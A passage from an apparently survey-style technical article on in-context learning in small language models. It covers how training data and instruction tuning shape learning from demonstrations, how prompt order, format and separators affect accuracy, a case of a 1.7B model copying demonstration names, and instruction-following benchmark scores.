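In-context learning lasted longer in wider models, and also when the training data had more characters or moderately skewed character frequencies. Adding layers didn't help consistently, and an 18-layer model reached a lower peak than a 12-layer one. Singh and colleagues suspect that in-context learning and memorizing labels compete for the limited space in which a transformer carries information from layer to layer. Penalizing large weights during training was the most reliable way to keep in-context learning from fading. It worked for as long as they ran the experiment, but left the model with few or no stored labels.

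This could especially affect small language models, because developers now train them on far more text than once seemed worthwhile for their size. However, Singh and colleagues did not test language models, and they think the many rare words in natural language may postpone the effect. OLMo 2 7B provides some evidence against the effect at that size, since it was still getting better at combining made-up endings after trillions of tokens.

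### Rearranging the text that language models read

Ordinary text contains few lists of inputs with their outputs, so a language model must learn from something else how to use demonstrations. Yanda Chen, Chen Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* that it learns from pairs of phrases that follow a similar template. In one of their examples, a medical text mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "infant mortality in 2013". The phrases differ, but the first makes it easier to guess that a year follows "in" in the second.

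They found such pairs by training the smallest GPT-2 model for one step on an earlier phrase and checking whether it then gave the last token of a later phrase a higher probability. If it did, the two phrases probably followed the same pattern. They replaced that last token with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. For comparison, they trained other copies on text with the same number of tokens replaced at random places.

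The table shows results for three of the sizes on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the last word of a list. The scores are percentage points above guessing, averaged over prompts with 64 to 128 demonstrations.

| GPT-2 model | Ordinary text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel phrases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345M | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744M | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
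| 1.6B | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Breaking the parallel phrases in the training text cut the score by 51% on average across the four model sizes, compared with 1.5% for random replacement. The 1.6B model trained on text with broken phrases did worse than the 345M model trained on ordinary text. Breaking the phrases impaired learning from the prompt, but the model could still do the tasks after fine-tuning. With 128 examples of each task, the 1.6B models trained on the two kinds of damaged text were about equally accurate (62.4% with the phrases broken and 62.1% with random replacement).

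Repeated wording explains only part of this. When Yanda Chen and colleagues kept the pairs of phrases that ended in the same two words and disrupted the others, the average score still fell by 38%. The score on copying fell by 82%, so models seem to learn even copying partly from phrases that aren't copies.

These models had already learned to use demonstrations before the experiment, so the random tokens may have taught them to rely less on that pattern. Training new models from scratch would give stronger evidence about where the ability comes from. The tasks were also easy, because models of this size fail most hard ones.

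If parallel phrases teach the ability, adding more of them should strengthen it. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Training to Learn in Context*, did this with GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million parameters. They started from 80 million paragraphs of web pages, Wikipedia and books, many of which contain a task without naming it. For example, a news item in which colleagues warmly wish a departing manager well expresses a sentiment, as a film review does. A search program found up to 20 paragraphs with the same implicit task, and the researchers joined them into one training passage. They kept the passage only if the paragraphs were easier to predict together than apart. The model trained equally on these passages and the original documents.

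| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, 4 demonstrations | Accuracy, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 770M | 55.2% | 58.2% |
| The same, with more training on ordinary documents | 770M | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| The same, with training on paragraphs grouped by task | 770M | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7B | 59.9% | 60.6% |

These are averages over seven text-classification datasets. Most of the improvement came from the grouping, since training on randomly joined paragraphs gave only 56.7% with four demonstrations. On 105 other tasks, most of them requiring written answers, the 770M model's score for overlap with a reference answer rose from 34.3 to 37.6, and the 2.7B model scored 37.3.

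The gains varied by task. With four demonstrations, accuracy on one set of film reviews rose from 50.3%, about chance, to 81.0%, but accuracy on deciding whether one sentence follows from another rose only from 50.8% to 54.5%. Only the largest PaLM model did well on that kind of sentence task with meaningless labels, so rearranging the training text probably doesn't remove every difference between small and large models.

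### Small models that keep up with larger ones

DeBERTa, Microsoft's 2020 family of models, learned to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, whereas GPT models learn only to predict the next word. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) showed that DeBERTa can do tasks from a prompt without further training, which few researchers had thought possible. The method adds hidden words to the end of the prompt, and the model fills them in one at a time. With one demonstration, the 1.5B version averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, nearly the same as the 175B GPT-3 (68.9).

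DeBERTa did much worse than the GPT-3 models on questions it had to answer from memory, as expected if storing facts takes more parameters than understanding a supplied passage. For the classification tests, Samuel used GPT-3's method, which ranks the permitted answers by probability, so the model couldn't reply in the wrong format. The SuperGLUE score therefore doesn't show that a 1.5B model would write Omar Haddad's record correctly.

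The model's training differed from GPT-3's in more than the choice of hidden words. It was trained on only 78 gigabytes of text but went over it dozens of times, for about a trillion tokens in total. Its training used about three times as much computation as that of the 1.3B version of GPT-3. The result is strong evidence that SuperGLUE doesn't require 175 billion parameters, but it doesn't show which part of DeBERTa's training was responsible.

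A small model might also do better if it had less to learn. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, trained a 165M-parameter model on 22 billion tokens of simplified English, keeping only text that consisted almost entirely of about 21,000 words from transcripts of speech to children. They tested it on eight language tasks, first in full and then with only the questions that used the same vocabulary. On the simplified questions, it averaged 0.64, compared with 0.62 for Pythia 1B and 0.67 for OPT 1.3B. On the full tests, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.61 for Pythia 1B and 0.45 for guessing.

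These scores are zero-shot, so they don't show learning from demonstrations. But they suggest that the size a model needs for a task depends partly on how much else it has to learn in training.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) redefines an ability as emergent if models with a high prediction error on general text lack it and models with a lower error have it. A small model trained on enough good text can reach a low error, so under this definition it can acquire an ability that appeared first in large models. The abilities in the study still appeared suddenly as the error fell, even under scoring that gives partial credit.

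### Practising with demonstrations

Developers can also teach in-context learning directly after a model's main training. MetaICL, introduced by Sewon Min and others in 2022, fine-tunes a model on many labelled datasets, with several examples from one dataset in each prompt. When Gu and colleagues reproduced the method with GPT-2 Large, accuracy with four demonstrations rose from 55.2% to 60.0%, a smaller gain than they got from grouping ordinary paragraphs. Part of the MetaICL gain came from familiarity with certain labels. The model did best on tasks with the answers "Yes" and "No", which were common in its training, but did much worse than the paragraph method when the same kind of choice used words such as "Correct" and "Wrong".

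Symbol tuning, which Jerry Wei and others proposed in 2023, avoids this by replacing the labels in the fine-tuning prompts with arbitrary symbols, so the model can work out the task only by comparing inputs with outputs. They applied it to Flan-PaLM models, which had not followed flipped labels at any size, and found that the models became much better at following them.

The choice of examples for this kind of training also matters. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of one to eight billion parameters on translation, database queries and semantic parsing (turning a request into a formal command). When the demonstrations in the training prompts were chosen at random, the models gradually stopped using them. After that, a closely related example in the prompt helped so little that a model fine-tuned without demonstrations did better. When the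 training demonstrations were always the ones most similar to the new input, the models did worse on inputs with no close match and were more prone to copy an answer whether or not it was relevant.

Malu and colleagues fixed both problems by mixing the two kinds of prompt and adding a third kind, in which one demonstration was usually similar to the input and the rest were random. To do well on these prompts, a model has to work out which demonstration is relevant. The mixed training was among the best methods at every level of similarity. Changing the training prompts, while keeping the model the same size, changed its tendency to make errors like returning Mei Tan's record for Omar Haddad.

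### Base models continue, instruction-tuned models answer

Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer a request instead of continuing a document. That helps a model that would otherwise ramble or return nothing, but it can hurt when the demonstrations call for a bare answer. This may be why the tuned Llama 3 8B was so reliable on the science questions but so unreliable on the gene arguments.

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, measured how few-shot accuracy changes between the two versions. Developers rarely publish copies of a model from the middle of instruction tuning, so the researchers made their own by mixing the weights:

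`mixed weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights)`

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the instruction-tuned one. The paper varies λ in steps of one eighth for 18 open models and tests each mixture on 21 few-shot tasks, including classification, question answering and finding names in text. The table shows some of the average scores, out of 100.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Best mixture | λ of best mixture |
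|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.9 | 50.5 | 52.8 | 5/8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 4/8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 |

All 18 models did best with λ below 1, and 17 of the mixtures beat both the base and the tuned version. The gains were modest, at most 2.5 points, for Llama 3 8B. But in a test in which another model judges replies to open-ended requests, the Llama 3 8B mixture that did best at few-shot learning had a win rate 16 percentage points lower than the tuned version's.

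Neither the base model nor its tuned version is generally better for few-shot prompts, since each scored higher in nine of the 18 pairs. In the Llama and Mistral families, the tuned version scored lower than the base model in earlier releases and higher in later ones, so developers may have learned to tune models without hurting few-shot performance as much.

İrsoy and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning makes models wordy, which causes trouble for software that expects a short answer. Wordiness can't be the whole explanation, because on some tasks they only compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so extra words could not lower the score. They also saw similar trends on individual datasets.

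### What size still adds

Size also affects these scores. The 8B and 70B base versions of Llama 3.1 are 9.7 points apart, about four times the largest gain from mixing weights. Llama 2 7B scores 7.5 points below Llama 3 8B, which is almost the same size, and 12.9 points below Llama 2 70B.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that part of such a gap would remain even with unlimited text. They start from a formula that earlier researchers fitted to the prediction error of many language models:

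`error = E + A / N^0.46 + B / D^0.51`

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. More text can shrink the last term almost to nothing but does not change the middle term. A tenfold increase in parameters cuts the middle term to about a third. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold indefinitely, so they use it as motivation, not proof.

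To see what larger models learn, researchers trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of general text mixed with examples of an invented task. In one version of the task, 100 tokens had a secret order, and each example gave two of them and the result of comparing them. The frequency of the examples ranged from about a thousand per batch of text to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the task from much rarer examples than smaller ones did, and they also correctly compared pairs that had not appeared in training.

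The researchers attribute this to interference. When a small model learns something from a rare example, updates from ordinary text largely undo it before the next example arrives. A larger model has enough capacity to retain it. Consistent with this, models learned less from 100 examples once every 100 batches than from the same total spread evenly at one per batch. Updates from ordinary text often disturbed the neurons the task relied on in a 20M model, but almost never did in a 1B model.

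On this account, much depends on the training data, because the small models could learn such tasks but saw them too rarely. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent may take fewer resources than making the model larger. Changes to the training data also helped GPT-2 Large, whose training paragraphs were grouped by task, and SmolLM2, which learned to combine endings from a small share of synthetic documents. But someone has to decide in advance which skills to make more frequent. A larger model also picks up rare skills that nobody planned for, which is an advantage if its users will ask for things its developers did not foresee.

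It is harder to say how far this applies to few-shot prompting, because the models learned the invented tasks during training and not from demonstrations in the prompt. It is also hard to say how far the small-scale evidence on training data applies. In the arithmetic experiments, a larger model needed more varied training before it could learn new rules, whereas in tests of language models with abstract or flipped labels, the larger ones usually learned more from the prompt. Gu and colleagues found that grouping paragraphs also helped at 1.5B parameters, but they did not try it on very large models because of the cost. Training a 7B and a 70B model on both ordinary and regrouped text would show whether regrouping narrows the gap between them or raises both scores equally.

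## How much depends on how the prompt is written?

The tuned Llama 3 8B was reliable on the science questions and almost useless on the gene arguments. The difference could be due to the task, the prompt or the software that ran the model. Since 2021, researchers have tried to isolate the prompt's effect by changing only its wording, layout or choice of examples for the same model and task.

### A lean towards certain answers

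In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 at 2.7B, 13B and 175B parameters. These were base models from 2020, so the figures are dated. In one test, the 2.7B model was given four film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and had to label a new one. Changing only the order of the four reviews could move its accuracy from 54.3%, hardly better than guessing, to 93.4%.

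Part of the explanation is that the model favoured some answers regardless of the new review. It leaned towards the label that was most frequent in the prompt (majority label bias) and the one that came last (recency bias). When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time, so here the last label outweighed the majority. GPT-3 also preferred words that are common in its training text (common token bias). When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally large classes, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

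These leanings also make the model copy answers from the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7B model four demonstrations and had it complete factual sentences, such as where a person was born. It repeated an answer from the demonstrations 50.2% of the time, though only 24.7% of the correct answers appeared there. In a wider count over three sets of demonstrations, the model overused the first two answers by about 8 percentage points each and the last two by 14 and 16. In the office prompt, Mei Tan's record comes last before Omar Haddad's line, so the model would be most likely to copy her record.

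To measure the lean, the researchers kept the demonstrations and put "N/A" where the new review would go. A model without a bias would give each label 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided by these probabilities:

`corrected score of a label = p(label, given the new input) / p(label, given "N/A")`

Suppose the model gives a new review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". This method, called contextual calibration, needs no further labelled examples. The table shows accuracy with eight demonstrations.

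| Test | 2.7B | 2.7B, calibrated | 175B | 175B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 54.0% | 82.0% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Topic of news stories | 50.8% | 72.7% | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| Type of question | 29.3% | 44.3% | 45.6% | 66.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 49.2% | 54.8% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Completing facts | 42.5% | 42.5% | 63.8% | 63.6% |

Before calibration, the 2.7B model's probabilities mostly separated the two labels on film reviews, but the cut-off between them was in the wrong place, so the model appeared to have learned nothing from eight examples. Calibration didn't improve fact completion, presumably because the model didn't know the answers.

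The method works best when the software compares the probabilities of a few allowed answers. For longer answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, which wouldn't repair a JSON record. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) adds that the correction can fail on tasks with several sentences per question because the bias estimate is sometimes inaccurate.

### The order of the examples

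Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested how the order of demonstrations affects accuracy in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 0.1B to 175B parameters. For most datasets they ran sets of four demonstrations in all 24 orders, but cost limited them to 12 orders of two sets for the 175B model. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across prompts in brackets.

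| Model | Film reviews, positive or negative | Sentences, subjective or objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5% (10.3) | 56.4% (9.1) |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8% (10.8) | 59.7% (10.4) |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0% (10.7) | 49.1% (2.9) |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9% (0.6) | 71.2% (7.3) |

On film reviews, the order of the examples stops mattering at 175B. On the other task, order still matters a good deal at 175B, and the 2.7B model gives steady results only because it is guessing whatever the order. Steadiness seems to depend on how well a model can do the task, and size helps to the extent that it makes the task easy.

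How well an order worked for one model did not predict how well it worked for another. The 24 orders' scores with the 2.7B and 175B models had a correlation of only 0.05. In most of the bad cases, the model gave nearly every input the same label, so Lu and colleagues had the model write its own unlabelled test inputs, then chose the order under which its answers to them were most evenly spread over the labels. For GPT-2 0.8B, this raised accuracy on film reviews from 74.5% to 84.8%. The best orders, chosen with hindsight, gave 88.9%.

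Newer models are much less sensitive to the order of demonstrations. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models from 0.5B to 27B, and also GPT-5-nano, with 8 to 28 demonstrations per prompt. When the same demonstrations were reordered, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points on average, nearly as much as when they were replaced with different ones. The standard deviation from reordering fell from 2.2 points at 0.5B to 1.2 at 7B in the Qwen2.5 family, but rose from 1.8 at 1B to 2.8 at 8B in the Llama 3 family. For GPT-5-nano it was 2.3. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on separate labelled examples was enough to reach 98% of the best accuracy.

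### Colons, spaces and separators

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed formatting details that hardly any reader would notice, such as a colon, a space or capital letters, and kept the wording, the examples and their order fixed. The three effects below are among the largest from their tests of single changes, which centred on Llama 2 7B with one demonstration.

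| Change to the format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Removing the space after `input::` and `output::` | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Writing "comment" and "answer" in small letters instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The first task has four possible answers, so a score of 4.3% is far below chance. With the colons, the model consistently chose wrong labels. These are extreme cases, and across 53 tasks and several models, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points. No format was good in general, and a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

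Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to prompt format. Llama 2 70B had a median gap of 17 points between its best and worst scores over 320 formats, and on one task the gap was 88 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6 points, but it was scored with a different method. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the result would reverse, also by at least two points, under another. A test that uses only one format can therefore rank the larger model below the smaller one.

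Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, reached a similar conclusion with 21 models from 770M to 70B. They built templates by combining different labels and separators, then tested random ones on four classification tasks. In the Falcon family, sensitivity to the template fell with size. When the models sorted encyclopedia entries after four demonstrations, the standard deviation across templates was 23 points at 1B, 18 at 7B and 6 at 40B. Yet for some of the largest models, on some tasks, it was still 35% of the average score. The best template for one model often did badly on another, even in the same family, so they suggest averaging a model's predictions over several templates, which raised the average score and made scores vary less.

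Accuracy can depend heavily on the single character that separates one demonstration from the next. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on instruction-tuned models, changing nothing else. On the MMLU exam, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o had an even wider gap, scoring 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". On commonsense questions, the gap was 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 29 for the 8B version.

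Small changes to the prompt can fix part of the problem. When Su and colleagues stated in the prompt which character separated the examples, Qwen2.5 7B gained 14 points on MMLU. When the prompt didn't name the character, a line break or an exclamation mark worked well. They also had models look up entries in a dictionary supplied in the prompt, and found that attention heads gave more weight to the tokens that held the answer when the separator was a good one.

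### What else a model picks up from the examples

A prompt writer can unknowingly remove something useful from the demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) changed one part of the demonstrations at a time, using models from 774M to 175B parameters. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by at most about 5 points, in line with what Pan and colleagues later found. Other changes had larger effects. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in several models, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels in the usual way.

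Much of the benefit therefore came from showing what the inputs look like and which answers are allowed. The evidence for this is weaker for models near 7B. The 6B GPT-J and a 6.7B model from Meta did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Those results used the usual method, in which the model reads the input and predicts the label. The alternative is to compute how probable the input is after each label and choose the label that makes it most probable. Voronov and colleagues found that this generally raised accuracy without changing the weights.

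Models also learn unintended patterns from the examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave five models of 2.7B to 8B parameters prompts in which the examples for one label were short and those for the other were long. The models then did worse on new inputs whose length didn't fit that pattern. The effect generally appeared at around eight examples and grew with more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three tokens between the labels was enough to cause it. Among OPT models from 350M to 6.7B parameters, the effect showed no consistent trend with size. Someone could easily introduce this bias by accident, for example by choosing short complaints and long compliments.

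Adding examples can hurt even when they are relevant. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven instruction-tuned models classify software requirements as describing either a function or a quality such as speed or security. They gave the models up to 160 examples, chosen for sharing distinctive words with the new input. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start, and beyond 20 examples it either guessed or put everything in one class.

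Tang and colleagues suggest that 8B parameters may be a threshold for making good use of examples, but their own results don't support this well. With the best number of examples for each model, Gemma 3 4B had an F1 of 0.93, the same as GPT-4o, and Mistral 7B had 0.91. The 3B model scored 0.48, but one weak model isn't enough to establish a threshold.

### "Alice Johnson"

One case from May 2026 has most of these problems. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) describes a program that finds personal information in documents and replaces it with invented details, so that the text stays natural. A language model, Bonsai 1.7B, invents the names, addresses and dates. It runs on an ordinary processor because of extreme quantization, which stores each parameter in about one bit, where 16 is common.

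Their first prompt always contained the same three demonstrations. Each had a line beginning "Real:" with a value and a line beginning "Fake:" with its replacement. The model often returned one of the demonstrated replacements whatever the input was:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Yang Juan, in Chinese characters | Alice Johnson |
| Yamada Taro, in Japanese characters | Alice Johnson |
| Müller-Schulz | Alice Johnson |
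| An address in north-west China | 123 Main Street, Boston MA 02101 |
| 11-Jul-1998 | 03/15/1985 |

The first demonstration of a name had the answer "Alice Johnson". The paper describes the three demonstrations as all English in one place, and as one English, one Japanese and one Spanish in another. If the second description is right, the model gave a Japanese person an English name even though the prompt included a Japanese example.

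Sadani and Kumar first suspected that quantization caused the failures. They ran five of the failing prompts on another version of the model, which stores about 1.58 bits per parameter, and got character-for-character identical output. They conclude that the prompt was the cause. This is limited evidence, because both versions are severely compressed and the test had only five prompts. They did not test an uncompressed version or a larger model.

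They then rewrote the prompt so that the program guesses the language of a name or address, or the format of a date, and picks three demonstrations from a matching pool of two to eight. It chooses them using a number calculated from the input, so different inputs tend to get different demonstrations. With the new prompt, Yang Juan became Li Wei, Müller-Schulz became Anna Becker, and 11-Jul-1998 became 05-Aug-2003. The program misclassified Yamada Taro, a Japanese name written in Chinese characters, as Chinese, so the replacement was a Chinese name.

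After the change, all 482 calls to the model gave valid answers. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the check rejected only outputs that were empty, identical to the input or nothing but punctuation. "Alice Johnson" would have passed. The first prompt had also produced no output identical to its input in 509 calls. Better evidence comes from the individual answers, which now fit the language and the date format.

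Even those answers were partly copied, since Li Wei and Anna Becker are both in the demonstration pools. In 160 English documents with 274 mentions of a person, the model used only ten different names, while a program that draws names at random used 31. The model's five most common names came from the "Real:" lines, which it was supposed to replace. A name-finding program trained on these documents had an F1 of 0.35, compared with 0.51 when trained on the documents with random names and 0.91 when trained on the originals.

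The copying therefore continued under the better prompt, but it was mostly harmless, partly because nearly any plausible name of the right kind is acceptable. Copying matters more in Omar Haddad's record. Rotating the office demonstrations would spread the copying over more people, but a copied record would still be wrong.

### Faults around the model

Even with a sensible prompt and a capable model, a request can fail because the software sends the prompt in the wrong format or mishandles the reply. The table shows how common failures of this kind might look in the office task.

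| Fault | What comes back | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| The software returns the prompt together with the answer | All four lines, ending in the right record | Echoing |
| No stop sequence | The right record, then invented people up to the length limit | Running on |
| No chat template around the request | Nothing, or text that ignores the request | Inability to follow instructions |
| A bare instruction to a base model | More text like the prompt, or a piece of it | Echoing |
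| A space after the last arrow | A record with a broken opening, or something else entirely | Invalid format |
| A bug in the program that runs the model | One word over and over | A repetition loop |

A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Llama-2 7B-hf repeats context of question directly from input prompt*, shows several of these. It has had 29,247 views, according to a list beneath a similar thread, *RAG LLM Generating the Prompt also at the response* (vpkprasanna, 2024). One reply points out that the user gave an instruction to the base model, and that the chat version would suit the job better. Another user describes a model that answers and then adds parts of the prompt until it reaches the maximum length. This is a sign of a missing stop sequence, a string, such as a line break, at which the software ends the output.

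A third participant explains that the library can return the prompt along with the answer, and that setting `return_full_text=False` prevents it. On Microsoft Azure's *Llama 2 7b* page, `return_full_text` is off by default. The same weights can therefore appear to repeat the prompt on one platform but not on another. This setting would repeat the prompt every time, but Mistral 7B v0.1 repeated it often rather than always in the gene test, so the setting is unlikely to be the whole cause there.

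A missing chat template is harder to spot. Instruction-tuned models train on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the chat template puts those markers around a new request. Hugging Face's *Llama 2 7B Chat GPTQ* page shows the template for Llama 2's chat models, which includes a marker that opens the instruction and a pair that encloses general rules for the model. In another thread, *meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf not generate response when prompt is long*, a user whose model gave no response to long prompts traced the problem to the missing template. This failure could easily be mistaken for a sign that the model is too small.

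A trailing space causes the same kind of tokenizer mismatch that disrupted the copying of random strings in *ICLEval*. In the three finished office lines, the space after the arrow is usually part of the same token as the opening brace, but a space at the end of the prompt becomes a token of its own. The closest available measurement is the 20-point difference Sclar and colleagues found from a space after the separator. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, can force a valid record in such cases but can't ensure that its contents are correct.

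Finally, the program that runs the model may be faulty. A user of a June 2025 development version of Modular's software reported in *Gemma-3-1b-it having trouble with long promts, unlike VLLM* that a 1B model answered very long prompts with "The. The. The." According to the title, this didn't happen under vLLM, another program for running models. Running the same prompt in a second program takes a few minutes and would catch this kind of fault.

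### Whether larger models need less care

One could still argue that needing a good prompt is itself a weakness of small models, if a large model answers correctly with almost any reasonable prompt and a 7B model does so only with a good one. This would matter in practice because people don't usually try 24 example orders and 30 separators when they write a prompt.

The objection is partly right. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger ones were less sensitive to trivial prompt changes, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Instruction tuning and demonstrations also reduced sensitivity. They measured sensitivity inside the model, by how much the effect of each combination of words on the answer changed with the prompt. These effects often changed a lot when the answer stayed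 the same, so higher sensitivity doesn't translate directly into lower accuracy.

Studies that measure accuracy disagree with one another. In the table, each figure is a deviation in accuracy across prompts, in percentage points.

| What varied | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of examples, film reviews | GPT-3 2.7B: 10.7 | GPT-3 175B: 0.6 |
| Order of examples, eight or more per prompt | Llama 3 1B: 1.8 | Llama 3 8B: 2.8 |
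| Template, encyclopedia entries | Falcon 7B: 18 | Falcon 40B: 6 |
| Prompt, chat models | Llama 2 7B: 13.3 | Llama 2 70B: 15.6 |
| Prompt format, questions about images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: 7.1 | Qwen2.5-VL 32B: 2.6 |
| Prompt format, questions about images | A smaller Gemma 3: 3.9 | Gemma 3 27B: 5.9 |

The chat-model figures come from *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which cites earlier tests where the 70B model scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. The image figures come from *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025). *Promptception* (2025), another study of models that read images, found that a 1B model was very sensitive to the prompt and that 8B and 38B models were about equally steady. If size generally helps, much of the benefit may come below 7B, and that part would not explain failures at 7B.

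Better prompting closes only part of the gap between small and large models. With eight demonstrations, Zhao and colleagues' 2.7B model averaged 50.0% on six classification tests, and the 175B model averaged 71.4%. Calibration raised these averages to 63.6% and 77.3%, removing about a third of the difference. The gap was much smaller when Tang and colleagues gave each of their newer models its own best number of examples. Llama 3.1 8B tied with DeepSeek-V3 (671B) at an F1 of 0.95 on the two-way task. When the models sorted requirements into 12 classes, Llama scored 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.92.

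## Can small models now return structured output reliably?

The successors of the small models in the failure reports follow format instructions much better, at least on IFEval, the test that developers quote most often. Jeffrey Zhou and others introduced it in 2023. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), it has about 540 prompts with 25 types of requirement, covering format (JSON or a list, for example), length, capital letters and content. A program checks the replies, and under the strictest scoring a reply passes only if it meets every requirement in its prompt. GPT-4 passed about 77% of the prompts under this scoring in 2023.

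### Scores for current models

Alibaba's Qwen team publishes scores for its Qwen3.5 models, released in early 2026, alongside scores for larger models. All the models in the table write out some reasoning before they answer. IFBench is a newer and harder test with 58 types of requirement.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 78.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 89.8 | 59.2 |
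| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 88.9 | 61.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 69.0 |

On IFEval, the 4B model does as well as GPT-OSS-120B, which has thirty times as many parameters. The 2B model scores about the same as GPT-4 did in 2023. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but GPT-4 is certainly far larger than the 2B model. Size matters more on IFBench, where the 120B model scores 10 points higher than the 4B model, though the 80B model scores below the 9B one.

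Some small models do much better when they write out their reasoning first. Qwen reports that the 2B model's IFEval score falls to 61.2 when it answers directly. But the 0.8B model scores higher without the reasoning (52.1) than with it.

Scores are less comparable between reports than within this table. *STAIF* (2026) gives Llama 3.1 8B Instruct four IFEval scores, from 64.8 to 78.1. The lowest counts only replies that meet every requirement exactly, while the highest counts each requirement separately and ignores small extras such as an introductory line. Qwen's model card doesn't state which scoring method was used.

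Models of similar size also differ widely. Wizwand's *Other on IFEval* leaderboard collects scores from papers, and its entries from the first half of 2026 include Falcon-H1R 7B at 86.3, OLMo 3 7B at 84.7, MiniCPM-4.1 8B at 77.5 and a reasoning version of the 8B Ministral 3 at 70.1. A companion leaderboard, *Instruction on IFEval*, lists Google's Gemma 4 E4B at 88.5, above the 2024 model Qwen2.5 72B at 84.3.

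Much of this variation comes from training done after the base model is finished. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same base weights, but *STAIF* reports that Tulu scores 78.2 on the strictest IFEval measure and Llama scores 64.8. The paper's training method, applied to an early version of Tulu 3 8B, raised the average of the four IFEval scores to 92.0, level with Google's Gemini 2.5. On IFBench, the trained model averaged 52.7 and Gemini 2.5 averaged 46.4.

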